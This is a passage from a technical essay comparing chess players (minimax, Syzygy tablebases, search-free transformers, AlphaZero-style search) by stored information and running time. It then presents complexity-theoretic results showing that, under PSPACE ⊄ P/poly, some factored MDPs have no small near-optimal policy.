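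Exhaustive minimax also repeats a lot of work, because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. To estimate the number of legal positions, Tromp (2025), in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, numbered a set of 8.7 × 10^45 candidates that includes all of them and drew two million at random. Tromp and helpers then determined whether each could arise in a game. About 5.5% could, which gives 4.82 × 10^44 legal positions with an error of less than 1%. A program that stored the value of every position it had solved would therefore examine only about 30 × 4.8 × 10^44 ≈ 1.4 × 10^46 moves, but it would have to hold a value for nearly every legal position in working memory.

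### Endgame tables

Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position, and found it equally impractical. People have since built one for positions with few pieces. A generator works backwards from checkmate, starting by marking every checkmate as lost for the player to move. It then marks as won any position with a move to a lost one, marks as lost any position whose moves all lead to won ones, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The remaining positions are draws. Captures and promotions lead to endings with different pieces, so the generator needs the tables for those endings first.

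The largest complete set of tables covers every ending with up to seven pieces, kings included. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, there are 423,836,835,667,331 legal seven-piece positions, and the tables take up 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. Generating them took five months on two machines, one with 384 threads and more than a terabyte of memory. In the longest seven-piece win, the defender can delay White's winning capture for 1,034 half-moves (moves by one side). To choose a move, a player looks up the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best outcome.

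Early in 2026 the free chess site Lichess added tables for some eight-piece endings, described in Lichess' *Op1*. They cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote unless something is captured first, so the generator can skip most of the other eight-piece tables. These positions make up 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10^16 legal positions with eight pieces, but about half of those that occur in real games. They take 63 tebibytes, or about 1.1 bits each. To look up a position, the program does a binary search in an index held in memory, reads once from disk, and decompresses part of a block. If it guesses the wrong winner, it needs a second lookup, and draws always need two.

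In 2026 Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy format and writes as syzygy, released a generator that can in principle build the complete eight-piece set on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*). The set has 2,520 tables, and he estimates its size at 1.5 to 2 petabytes. Two of the tables were ready in May 2026. The table for four knights against two rooks took 5 hours and 40 minutes to build, but it is 48 times smaller than some others because identical pieces are interchangeable. De Man does not expect a full set before the end of 2030, and sees storage and distribution as the main obstacle.

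Adding an eighth piece multiplies the number of positions by about 90. If the rate of 0.35 bits per position held for the whole game, a table of all legal positions would need about 1.7 × 10^44 bits. At one bit per silicon atom, it would weigh 8 × 10^18 kilograms, about a ten-thousandth of the Moon's mass. Nobody will build such a table, but its size is far below Lloyd's limit of 10^90 bits, and the 10^46 or so steps needed to fill it are far below the limit of 10^120. Merging all the histories that lead to the same position is already a form of compression, and in chess it is enough to bring the table within these universal physical limits, which a table with one row for each possible game would exceed.

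All these tables have a tiny K, because the generator's code describes them completely. Storing the 18.4 terabytes saves the player from repeating five months of work. How much the tables help depends on what else the player can do. *Tablebase suggestion*, a forum thread, reports 50,000 games between two copies of Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, only one of which had six-piece tables. That copy came out ahead by 1.3 Elo, with a margin of error of 1.5. Stockfish's own search evidently handles most of these endings well enough without the tables.

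### Networks that move without searching

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how much of a search-based chess engine's skill a network can learn in advance. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning and would have taken a single processor 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer (the type of network behind language models) with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates, sorted into 128 bins. To play, the network scores each legal move once, without exploring any replies, and picks the best.

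The network cannot be a lookup table. Its training data included 530 million positions, about one in 10^36 of those that exist, and most games soon reach a position outside that set. The training labels alone would not fit in the network, because they take 107 billion bits at seven bits each, while its 270 million parameters take 4.3 billion bits at 16 bits each.

In a tournament between engines, this network reached 2299 Elo, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a good approximation of Stockfish's search but cannot yet imitate it perfectly. In fast online games against humans, the network was rated 2895, which they call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to that label because online ratings run well above those from ordinary tournaments and nobody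 has tested such a network at slow time controls. The only other evidence they found from play against humans is a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a 15-layer network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, won it 5–0 against a player rated above 2100, choosing each move in a single pass.

The newest search-free players come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026). Their transformer represents each of the 64 squares separately and adjusts the links between squares to suit the position on the board. A version with 191 million parameters was trained on games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. It reaches 2374 Elo with 7.6 billion floating-point operations (FLOPs) per move when it names a move directly, and 2466 with 152 billion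 when it scores the position after each legal move. These ratings share an anchor with those of Ruoss and colleagues, whose network reaches 2299 with 427 billion. The newer network is smaller but has better training and design, and when it names a move directly, it plays better than theirs with about a fifty-sixth of the computation.

Forced mates remain a weakness of trained networks. Miłosz and colleagues started from a 191-million-parameter Chessformer network that found mate in four in 77% of test positions, and raised this to 81% with about two thousand further steps of self-play training. A mate in four lasts seven half-moves, so a plain minimax program of a few kilobytes would find them all, but slowly, by examining about 30^7, or 2 × 10^10, sequences. Getting better at such puzzles does not guarantee better play, since a version trained only on puzzles made the largest gains on them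 but lost about 260 Elo in playing strength.

### Search guided by a network

AlphaZero, the chess program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, combines both approaches. Its network gives each legal move a in a position s a prior probability P(s, a), and estimates who will win. A search then explores the game tree one new position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the move with the highest value of

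Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the average result found so far after the move, N(s, a) is the number of visits to that move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. Moves with a good record get visits, and so do promising moves that the search has neglected. The network evaluates the new position at the end of the path, and the search passes the result back to every move along the way. In training, the network learns to predict the visit counts and the outcomes of games played like this, which makes the next round of search better.

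The precomputation for AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 more to update the network, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Training a chess network can now cost very little. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from scratch in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. The run included 3.25 million games and an estimated 100 billion search steps. Braun measured its strength against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, with 100 games per match. The network reached 1658 Elo without search, 2456 with 100 searches per move, 2925 with 1,000, 3114 with 10,000, and 3251 with 100,000, which take an estimated five seconds or less.

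The best engines also combine search with a network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, on a different scale from the ratings above.

The table's storage figures for networks assume 16 bits per parameter, and its working-memory figures are rough estimates based on the sizes of the networks and search trees. The 16,000 bits for minimax is an assumed size for a compact program.

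| Player | Stored information | Working memory | Running time per action | Precomputation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive minimax (Shannon) | 16,000 bits | about 1 kB | 10^120 variations | none | perfect |
| Seven-piece tables (revoof) | 1.5 × 10^14 bits | small | a few disk reads per legal move | five months, two machines | perfect outcome, up to seven pieces |
| Complete eight-piece tables, projected (syzygy) | 1.2–1.6 × 10^16 bits | small | a few disk reads per legal move | 2 of 2,520 tables ready in May 2026 | perfect outcome, eight pieces |
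| Search-free transformer, 2024 (Ruoss and colleagues) | 4.3 × 10^9 bits | about 1 MB | 4.3 × 10^11 FLOPs | 8,864 days of Stockfish, plus training | 2299 |
| Search-free Chessformer, 2026 (Monroe and colleagues) | 3.1 × 10^9 bits | about 1 MB | 7.6 × 10^9 FLOPs | self-play games at 600 positions per move, plus training | 2374, same anchor |
| Small network with search, 2026 (Braun) | 1.0 × 10^8 bits | tens of MB | 100,000 searches, under 5 seconds | 2.5 days on eight graphics cards | 3251, Stockfish 13 scale |

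### What Kt makes of these players

For exhaustive minimax, the running time adds 399 bits, the same as for Lloyd's limit, or about ten more if each variation takes a thousand steps. So

Kt(minimax) ≤ 16,000 + 399 ≈ 16,400.

For the 270-million-parameter network, the same calculation gives

4.3 × 10^9 + log₂(4.3 × 10^11) ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 + 39.

By these figures, the player that would need more than the age of the universe to make its first move is about 260,000 times simpler than the one that has played thousands of games, and about 6,000 times simpler than Braun's small network. Kt counts only the logarithm of running time, so even a huge speedup lowers it very little. A program that stores solved positions reduces the work from 10^120 variations to about 10^46 moves, a saving of 74 orders of magnitude, but this lowers the bound on Kt by only 246 bits, or 1.5%.

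KT ranks the two players correctly. The network scores about 4 × 10^11, most of it running time, while minimax scores 10^46 even in its improved form. This version of minimax also needs around 10^44 bits of working memory, which none of these measures counts separately.

A self-play network can be described by the code that trained it as well as by its weights. The code is much shorter, but the comparison so far has used the weights.

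### One hundred bytes, fifty thousand or a billion

Michele Campolo and Steven Byrnes discussed this in 2020 in the comments on Campolo's post *Goals and short descriptions*, which proposes that an agent's goal is a short description of its behaviour. Campolo writes a trained policy as π = RL(p(D)), where D is data about the environment, p is a procedure that turns D into rewards, and RL is a learning algorithm. For chess, p is very short because it only has to recognise a win.

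Byrnes objected that "win at chess" seems much simpler than all the calculations of a network with millions of parameters. An agent can search for an action that achieves its goal, or it can use a function that maps observations directly to actions. Byrnes wrote that search is generally a simpler algorithm and needs less data, but takes longer when the agent has to act. Campolo replied that, given D, the descriptions of minimax and an ideal learning procedure stay the same length when the board grows, whereas a lookup table needs new entries.

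Byrnes then gave a hypothetical example in which 50,000 bytes of code train an AlphaZero-like agent whose network has a billion parameters and takes up a billion bytes. The part of the code that checks for checkmate takes 100 bytes. He asked whether the complexity of the trained player is 100 bytes, 50,000 bytes or a billion. Byrnes guessed that Campolo would say 50,000, because a machine could spend a year on self-play and then immediately run the resulting network, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. Byrnes had been thinking about the algorithms running while the agent acts, and concluded that he and Campolo had been discussing different things. Campolo still found the comment useful and admitted that D needed a more exact definition.

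The 100 bytes cover only the goal, for someone who already has the rules and a procedure that turns goals into play. Campolo assumed an ideal procedure that finds the optimal policy. Real training doesn't find it, so "win at chess" describes a perfect player, not the trained one with its particular mistakes. Reproducing those mistakes requires the training code or the weights.

Whether to count the 50,000 bytes of training code or the billion bytes of weights depends on the time limit. Suppose the year of training takes 3 × 10^22 steps and one move by the finished network takes 10^11. If t is 10^23, K^t is at most about 400,000 bits, which is Campolo's answer. If t is 10^12, training takes too long, and the shortest description anyone has is the eight billion bits of weights. Kt favours the training code, since a year of computing adds only 75 bits. KT favours the weights, at about 10^11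 against 3 × 10^22 for the training code.

An agent that stored only the training code would also have to repeat the year of self-play before every move. It can avoid this by keeping the weights, but they then count as stored information. Byrnes is therefore right about what a device must store to play at normal speed. Campolo's figure measures how much the designers had to supply, which also matters. It correctly implies that nobody wrote a billion bytes of chess knowledge, and that nearly the same code would train a player for a larger board.

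Campolo's figure has practical limits because, as Braun notes, exact weights depend on hardware and timing and can vary between runs of the same code. The code therefore describes a family of similar players. A particular player has a short description only if its training run is fully repeatable, with random numbers generated from a stored seed. The network of Ruoss and colleagues has no known 50,000-byte description, since its training also requires 10 million human games. Even at one bit for each of their 530 million positions, the games would take up about an eighth as much space as the weights.

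Byrnes added that, with unlimited time and storage, one can turn any searching agent into one that acts without searching by training on a googol (10^100) of its decisions. Ruoss and colleagues tried this approach with 15.3 billion labels, and their network was rated 412 Elo below its teacher.

### How much search does training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones directly measured the trade-off between training compute and search during play in Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots. For the 9 × 9 board, Jones then had snapshots play with search trees of 1 to 512 positions. Ten times as much training compute allowed search to be cut by a factor of about 15 at the same strength, down to a tree with a single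 position.

Since log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18, a player's strength stays constant if search per move s and training compute C satisfy

s ∝ C^(−1.18).

At this rate, replacing a 512-position search takes about 200 times the training. Training is done once, while search is repeated at every move. Tenfold training adds 9C of training compute and removes 14s/15 of search compute per move, so it reduces total compute after about 9.6 C/s moves.

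Jones had expected search during play to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that could arise.

The Hex results also qualify Campolo's point about larger boards. The training code stays the same, but the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each step in board size. Jones's largest networks also grew, from 4 layers of 2 neurons on the smallest board to 8 layers of 1,024 on the largest. A description that includes the weights therefore grows with the board.

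*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports, following earlier work by Neumann and Gros, that strength also rises steadily with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. The paper does not extend the trade-off between training compute and search to those games, and in chess the rate of that trade-off is clearly not constant. Braun's first 100 searches per move added 798 Elo, while the last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000, added 137. Some of this decline may come from the longer searches exploring up to 16 paths at once, which makes each search slightly less efficient.

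Further training of the same network had almost stopped helping. Over another 9.2 hours, the average rating at 64 searches per move rose by 3 Elo. At that stage, no realistic amount of extra training would have matched the gain from even a modest increase in search. For further progress, Braun suggests a larger network, deeper search during self-play, and more varied or fresher data.

A better network of the same size can still replace search. Monroe and colleagues compared their 191-million-parameter Chessformer with an older Leela network of 195 million parameters. When the networks chose moves without search, Chessformer led by 278 Elo. Inside the full Leela engine, over 2,000 games at three time controls, it led by more than 100. The smaller margin suggests that search makes up for part of a network's weakness, though strong engines also draw many games, which brings their ratings closer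 together.

Braun found the opposite tendency with smaller networks. One student, trained to imitate a larger network, trailed it by 176 Elo when each ran 25 searches and by 258 Elo when each ran 250. Apparently the better network also benefited more from the additional searches.

More search can also make up for less stored information. Braun trained a student with 470,000 parameters, 13.4 times fewer than the full network. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2873 Elo, close to the 2925 that the full network reached with 1,000. The student took about 94 million fewer bits to store but needed a hundred times as many searches. Each search was faster, but not by a factor of 13. In Braun's timing test, another student of almost the same size managed only 2.9 times as many searches as its teacher in the same time, because updating the search tree and moving data take time regardless of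 the network's size. If that ratio also holds for the 470,000-parameter student, it needs about 34 times as long per move to play nearly as well as the full network.

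## Planning problems whose good policies have no small circuit

In chess, a fast network with only a few hundred million parameters can replace much of a slow search. But if a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, there are planning problems for which every small, fast policy does badly from some starting points, however much computation went into preparing it.

### Worlds too large to list

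A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of planning when actions have uncertain results. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent sees the current state, which contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected reward from every state.

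*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2011) uses an example of ten coins to show how quickly an explicit table for such a process grows. Each of ten actions tosses one coin, which is nearly a full description of the process. But the coins have 2^10 joint states, and the table needs a probability for every combination of action, state and next state, so it contains 10 × 2^10 × 2^10, or about 10.5 million, numbers.

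A factored MDP has a short description. Its state consists of n variables, and for each variable the description lists the few others that influence its next value and gives a small table of probabilities. With 300 binary variables, two actions, and each variable depending on at most ten others, the description needs at most 300 × 2 × 2^10 = 614,400 probabilities, although the process has 2^300 states.

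A policy for this process also has 2^300 entries, so it is useful only in a shorter form. The earlier bound on K guarantees a short program for the optimal policy, but it does not imply that there is always a small form that also acts quickly.

Researchers already knew that computing an optimal policy from a factored description is intractable, but a hard problem can have a short solution, so this didn't show whether good policies have small circuits. Liberatore's extreme example is the halting problem. The solution for any program is a single bit, yet no algorithm finds that bit for every program. A valid three-colouring of a graph is also short, a list with one colour per vertex, however long it takes to find. Good policies for factored MDPs might all have been small but hard to find, and then enough precomputation would have solved the problem.

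### Circuits with unlimited preparation

P/poly is the class of yes-or-no problems that small circuits can solve, regardless of how the circuits are found. For each input length n, a circuit with at most p(n) gates must solve the problem, where p is a fixed polynomial. Equivalently, a program must be able to solve the problem in polynomial time when given "advice", a string of polynomial length that can depend only on n. The weights of a trained network are advice in this sense.

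The definition of P/poly doesn't limit the work that produces the advice. If the right answer depends only on the length of the input, one bit of advice per length is enough, even when no algorithm can compute that bit from the length. P/poly therefore contains problems that no algorithm solves. If a problem lies outside P/poly, even unlimited precomputation will not give it a fast solution of polynomial size.

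PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in n, however long it runs. Exhaustive game search, such as Shannon's minimax, typically needs only that much memory. In 1981 Stefan Reisch proved that deciding who wins from a given position in Hex, when the board can be any size, is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. The conjecture here is PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, meaning that at least one problem in PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits.

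Suppose that for every board size, a polynomial-size circuit chose a perfect move in every Hex position. We could then find out who wins from any position by letting the circuit play both sides to the end, which takes at most one move per cell. Wiring together one copy of the circuit for each move would give a single polynomial-size circuit that decides the winner. Deciding the winner is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, so all of PSPACE would lie in P/poly. If PSPACE is not contained in P/poly, as conjectured, then perfect Hex has no polynomial-size policy.

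This argument applies only to policies that play perfectly. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) gives a stronger result that rules out small circuits even for mediocre policies.

### Merlin as the agent, Arthur as the environment

The construction starts from a game between two players, Arthur and Merlin. Arthur can toss coins and compute for polynomial time, while Merlin has unlimited computing power. Both see an input x, and Merlin tries to convince Arthur that x belongs to a language L, meaning the set of inputs for which the correct answer is yes. Arthur asks random questions, Merlin replies, and in the end Arthur accepts or rejects. The protocol is sound and complete if

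- for every x in L, Merlin has a strategy that makes Arthur accept, and
- for every x outside L, Arthur rejects with overwhelming probability, whatever Merlin replies.

For the colouring problem, Merlin can send a colouring and Arthur can check it. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, proved that every language in PSPACE has such a protocol if Merlin and Arthur can exchange polynomially many messages. Merlin can therefore convince Arthur of the result of an exponentially long computation, one too long for Arthur to repeat.

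Allender and colleagues turn this game into a factored MDP.

1. Take a language L in PSPACE but not in P/poly, which exists if the conjecture is true, and write Arthur's side of its protocol as a Turing machine (a simple computer with a tape and a moving head).
2. The state of the MDP is Arthur's configuration, meaning the tape contents, the position of the head and the machine's internal state. Because Arthur runs for polynomial time, a polynomial number of bits is enough.
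3. The agent plays Merlin. It has two actions, 0 and 1. When Merlin is due to reply, the action is the next bit of the reply. When Arthur tosses a coin or computes, both actions have the same effect.
4. Each bit of the next configuration depends on a constant number of bits in the current one, since the head changes only the cell where it stands. The dynamics therefore have a short factored description.
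5. One bit of the state records whether Arthur has accepted, and the reward depends on that bit alone. An accepting run is worth 1 in total and a rejecting run 0.

There is one MDP for each input length n, and its starting states are the inputs of that length. From the starting state containing x, the maximum expected reward equals the highest probability with which any Merlin could make Arthur accept. This probability is 1 if x is in L and close to 0 otherwise.

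Suppose a polynomial-size circuit plays Merlin well enough to earn at least 1% of the optimum from every starting state. We could then decide whether x is in L by running the circuit against a simulated Arthur 100,000 times and answering yes if Arthur ever accepts. If x is in L, Arthur accepts each run with probability at least 0.01, so the chance that he rejects every run is at most 0.99^100,000, which is less than 10^−436. If x is not in L, and Arthur wrongly accepts each run with probability at most 2^−2,000, the chance of a wrong yes over all 100,000 runs is below 10^−596.

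There are only about 10^301 inputs of 1,000 bits, so by Adleman's argument a stored sequence of coin tosses can replace the random ones. This gives an ordinary polynomial-size circuit that decides L. But L was chosen because it has no such circuits, so the supposed policy cannot exist for every n.

The theorem applies even when a policy needs to earn much less than 1% of the optimal reward. If PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, there is a family of factored MDPs such that, for any polynomials s and q, there are infinitely many n for which no circuit of size s(n) computes a policy whose expected reward exceeds 1/q(n) of the optimum. Allender and colleagues extend this to an exponentially small fraction of the optimum, under the stronger assumption that Arthur–Merlin games with a constant number of questions cannot decide all of PSPACE.

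The bad starting states need not be so rare that nobody would meet them. Allender and colleagues point out that L can be chosen so that every small circuit does very badly on a non-negligible share of states. They use an earlier reduction from worst cases to average cases. For suitable languages, one can work out the answer for any input from the answers for several other inputs, each of which looks random on its own. A circuit that failed on only a tiny share of inputs could then be used to build another that is right on all of them. But "non-negligible" can mean a share like one in n, so small policies could still do well most of the time.

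### A perfect pursuer that nobody can build

Merlin's optimal policy can be described by Arthur's program, the number n, and an instruction to choose the bit that gives the highest chance of acceptance, so K hardly grows with n. Exhaustive search can carry out this instruction in polynomial memory but takes exponential time, so Kt grows only polynomially. If the conjecture is true, KT and circuit size grow faster than any polynomial, as does K^t when t is polynomial in n.

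The diagonal construction described earlier also produced a compressible policy that no device could carry out, without relying on a conjecture, but that policy was an arbitrary table with no evident purpose. Merlin's policy is optimal for a goal that depends on a single bit, in a world with a short description. Policies of this type make compressibility look like a sign of goal-directedness, yet no agent whose size and running time per action grow only polynomially can carry out Merlin's.

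Liberatore distinguishes two ways to plan. An agent can work out the whole policy in advance and then look up or compute each action quickly, or it can work out the best action only for each state it reaches. For Merlin's problem, the first way needs too much stored information and the second takes too long. An agent can also combine the two, as chess engines do with great success. If the stored information and the search per action are both polynomial, the agent is still equivalent to a polynomial-size circuit, so the theorem applies to it too.

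### Liberatore's random formulas

Liberatore independently proved a similar result, also first published in 2002. In Liberatore's construction, the MDP itself generates the hard question. The agent's first actions append random literals (variables or their negations) to an initially empty sequence until it forms a formula with (2n)^3 conditions of three literals each. The agent then declares the formula satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and n further actions generate a random assignment of truth values.

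If the agent declared "unsatisfiable", the reward is 2. If it declared "satisfiable", the reward is 2^(n+1) when the random assignment satisfies the formula and 1 when it doesn't. Suppose that k of the 2^n assignments satisfy it. The expected reward for declaring "satisfiable" is then

(k/2^n) · 2^(n+1) + (1 − k/2^n) · 1 = 2k + 1 − k/2^n,

which is 1 if k = 0 and more than 2 otherwise. An optimal policy must therefore be right about every formula that can come up.

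The process depends on n but not on any particular formula, so one circuit for its optimal policy would settle every formula with n variables. If such circuits had polynomial size, NP would lie in P/poly. Karp and Lipton showed in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for all", as in "there is a move such that for all replies there is a move…". If it collapsed to the second level, two alternating quantifiers could express everything that any larger fixed number can, which most complexity theorists think is false.

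Liberatore acknowledges that the rival theorem is stronger in two respects. It rests on a safer assumption, PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, since NP is part of PSPACE, and it also covers policies that are only approximately optimal. The second difference matters a great deal because a trivial policy can be almost as good as the optimal one, even though the optimal one may have no small circuit. For n = 10, Liberatore's process generates 8,000 random conditions. A given assignment satisfies each of them with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^10 × (7/8)^8,000, or about 10^−461. A policy that always declares "unsatisfiable" would therefore lose less than 10^−460 in expected reward.

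A second proof in the same paper is based on how much computation it takes to evaluate a policy. If every factored MDP had a small optimal policy, one could guess a small policy and calculate its expected reward to test whether a given reward is achievable. That would put the test in a class called NP^PP, where PP stands for problems that amount to counting solutions. But the test is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, and few researchers believe that NP^PP contains all of PSPACE.

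When an agent sees only part of the state, its policy has to use the history, as most real agents' policies do. Liberatore cites a 1987 theorem by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that covers this case. Unless PSPACE equals the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, no polynomial amount of stored information is enough to choose optimal actions quickly in every such problem, even if the description lists every state explicitly. So a problem with a modest number of states may still have no small policy that chooses optimal actions quickly.

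### Simple dynamics, complicated values

Both theorems compare the size of a policy with the size of the world's description. Many learning algorithms instead store the Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for taking an action in a state and acting optimally from then on. The agent picks the action with the highest value. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) compares the Q-function with the dynamics and proves a gap without relying on any conjecture. This is possible because the paper considers a much weaker type of circuit, whose depth stays constant as the input grows, although each gate may have any number of inputs.

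In the first example, the state is a string of n bits, an action flips any two of them, and the only reward is for reaching the string of all zeros. Small constant-depth circuits can compute both the dynamics and the reward. But flipping two bits never changes whether the number of ones is odd or even, so the reward is reachable exactly when that number is even. A circuit for the optimal values would therefore also compute the parity of n bits, and a result from the 1980s shows that constant-depth circuits for parity need exponential size.

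In their broader class, a pointer moves along n bits. The agent can flip the bit at the pointer or let the pointer move on, and it earns a reward of 1 per step once all the bits match a target and the pointer has reached the end. If d bits are wrong at the start, the best policy earns n + 1 − d. The leading binary digit of d shows whether most of the bits are wrong, and constant-depth circuits also need exponential size to compute a majority. Zhu and colleagues prove that the gap remains, with probability close to 1, in a version where flipping works only when a randomly chosen condition on the bits holds.

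Good policies for these problems are still easy to represent. The proof itself contains an optimal policy for the pointer problem, which is to flip the current bit if it is wrong and otherwise move on. A small constant-depth circuit can compute this policy. In the parity problem, an agent can flip any two ones without calculating parity, because if it starts with an odd number of ones, nothing it does will earn a reward. Even the values are hard to compute only for constant-depth circuits. A circuit without that depth limit can count n bits with about 5n gates, and a single artificial neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, can represent n + 1 − d exactly.

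Zhu and colleagues tested how well small neural networks can fit each function. They trained agents in five simulated robotics tasks, including a hopping leg, a two-legged walker and a four-legged "ant". They then fitted networks with two hidden layers of 32 units to the dynamics, the rewards and the learned Q-function, and divided each squared error by the average squared size of the target. In all five tasks, the error was much larger for the Q-function than for the dynamics or the rewards. Networks of other sizes and two other ways of estimating the Q-function gave the same ordering.

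These results fit the theory, but they may have little to do with constant-depth circuits. Each value depends on many future steps and is estimated imperfectly, while the simulator supplies the exact dynamics and rewards. The experiments also didn't measure how hard the policies were to fit. The agents' own networks apparently had only two hidden layers of 256 units, which suggests that competent policies for these tasks are small.

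A follow-up, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), adds policies to the comparison and proposes a hierarchy in which the dynamics are the easiest to represent, then the optimal policy, then the optimal value function. Liberatore gives a simple explanation for why policies come before values. If each action has only a few possible outcomes, a small circuit for the values yields a small policy, because the agent can look one step ahead and compare actions. Computing a policy's values requires averaging over whole futures, and under standard assumptions no small circuit can do this in some cases. In Merlin's problem each action has at most two outcomes, so the lack of a small policy rules out a small value function too.

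### The conjecture in late 2026

Nobody has proved PSPACE ⊄ P/poly. After OpenAI published solutions or progress on 372 open problems in October 2026, Aaronson (2026) noted in *Podcast about the Topic* that neither P ≠ NP nor NEXP ⊄ P/poly was among them. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains PSPACE, so a proof of PSPACE ⊄ P/poly would also have proved NEXP ⊄ P/poly.

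Lower bounds for unrestricted circuits are hard to prove. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a paper on matrix multiplication that also includes an AI model's proof that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear in n, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Ryan Williams of MIT called the area essentially a black hole for research since the early 1970s, as Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reports. The conjecture requires growth faster than every polynomial, and the new bound grows much more slowly than that. If a were 1, the bound for an input of a million bits would be only about 20 million gates, up to a constant factor.

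Much larger bounds exist for more powerful classes. Ren and Williams (2026), in *Near-Maximum Circuit Lower Bounds for Exponential Time with Merlin-Arthur Queries*, prove that some problems need about 2^n/n gates, close to the most that any problem can need. But solving these problems takes exponential time, one bit of advice, and an oracle for a type of Merlin–Arthur verification, which is far more than polynomial memory is believed to provide. Atserias and Müller (2026), in *From Gödel incompleteness to the consistency of circuit lower bounds*, prove a weaker kind of result, that a weak theory of arithmetic cannot refute circuit lower bounds for exponential time. The separations their method needs for PSPACE are still unknown.

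Expert confidence is some evidence for the conjecture, though many researchers were similarly confident in the Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026. *Shock, vindication, regret*, in The Standard, reports that hundreds of studies relied on that hypothesis and quotes Williams as a long-standing sceptic. The conjecture that PSPACE ⊄ P/poly is much safer, because it would fail only if every problem solvable with polynomial memory had small circuits, whereas the refuted hypothesis concerned a specific rate of growth for one problem.

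A proof of P ≠ NP may also have become more likely. Root.cz reports that Aaronson, reacting to the results of November 2026, felt for the first time that one might not be far off. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir was more cautious, telling New Scientist that the chance of resolving the question had perhaps risen from 1% to 5%. P ≠ NP alone would not be enough for the theorem about policies, because it rules out fast algorithms but not small circuits that no efficient procedure can find.

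No proof can avoid the conjecture that PSPACE is not contained in P/poly. Liberatore shows that if P = PSPACE, every factored MDP with a short horizon has a small optimal policy. The same reasoning works if PSPACE is contained in P/poly, because polynomial memory is enough to find the best action in any given state. So for short horizons, some factored MDPs have no small optimal policy if and only if the conjecture is true.

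### Growth rates and ordinary environments

Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem describes only how circuit size grows and gives no bound at any particular n. The function n^(log₂ log₂ n) grows faster than every polynomial, yet it is only about nine billion at n = 1,000, and a device with nine billion gates is easy to build. At n = 1,000,000 it is about 8 × 10^25. The theorem also guarantees only that infinitely many values of n are hard, and these could lie far apart. Concluding that no physical device could play Merlin at n = 1,000 requires a more specific assumption, for example that the circuits need at least 2^(n/2) gates. At that size this is about 10^150, well over Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations for the universe. Such an assumption is plausible for some problems in PSPACE, but it is much stronger than PSPACE ⊄ P/poly.

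The environment in the proof is also unusually difficult. It can contain any computation that fits in polynomial memory, the reward is all or nothing, and the agent cannot avoid a hard input, because the input is its starting state. Most tasks give partial credit, and agents can often steer towards situations they handle well.

Large natural problems can be much easier than the worst case suggests. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is as hard in general as any problem in NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes an instance with 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route of 855,597 units. By June, other researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, less than a hundredth of a percent. Proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest took until May 2004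 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer. Finding an excellent route was far easier than proving it optimal, and an agent that has to visit all those places needs only the route.

Rare failures matter more when an opponent chooses the inputs. A policy that does well on 99.9% of inputs is good enough for a courier whose addresses come from ordinary customers, but an opponent who can find the remaining 0.1% can give the agent only those inputs.

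## Inverting a function: storage exchanged for time

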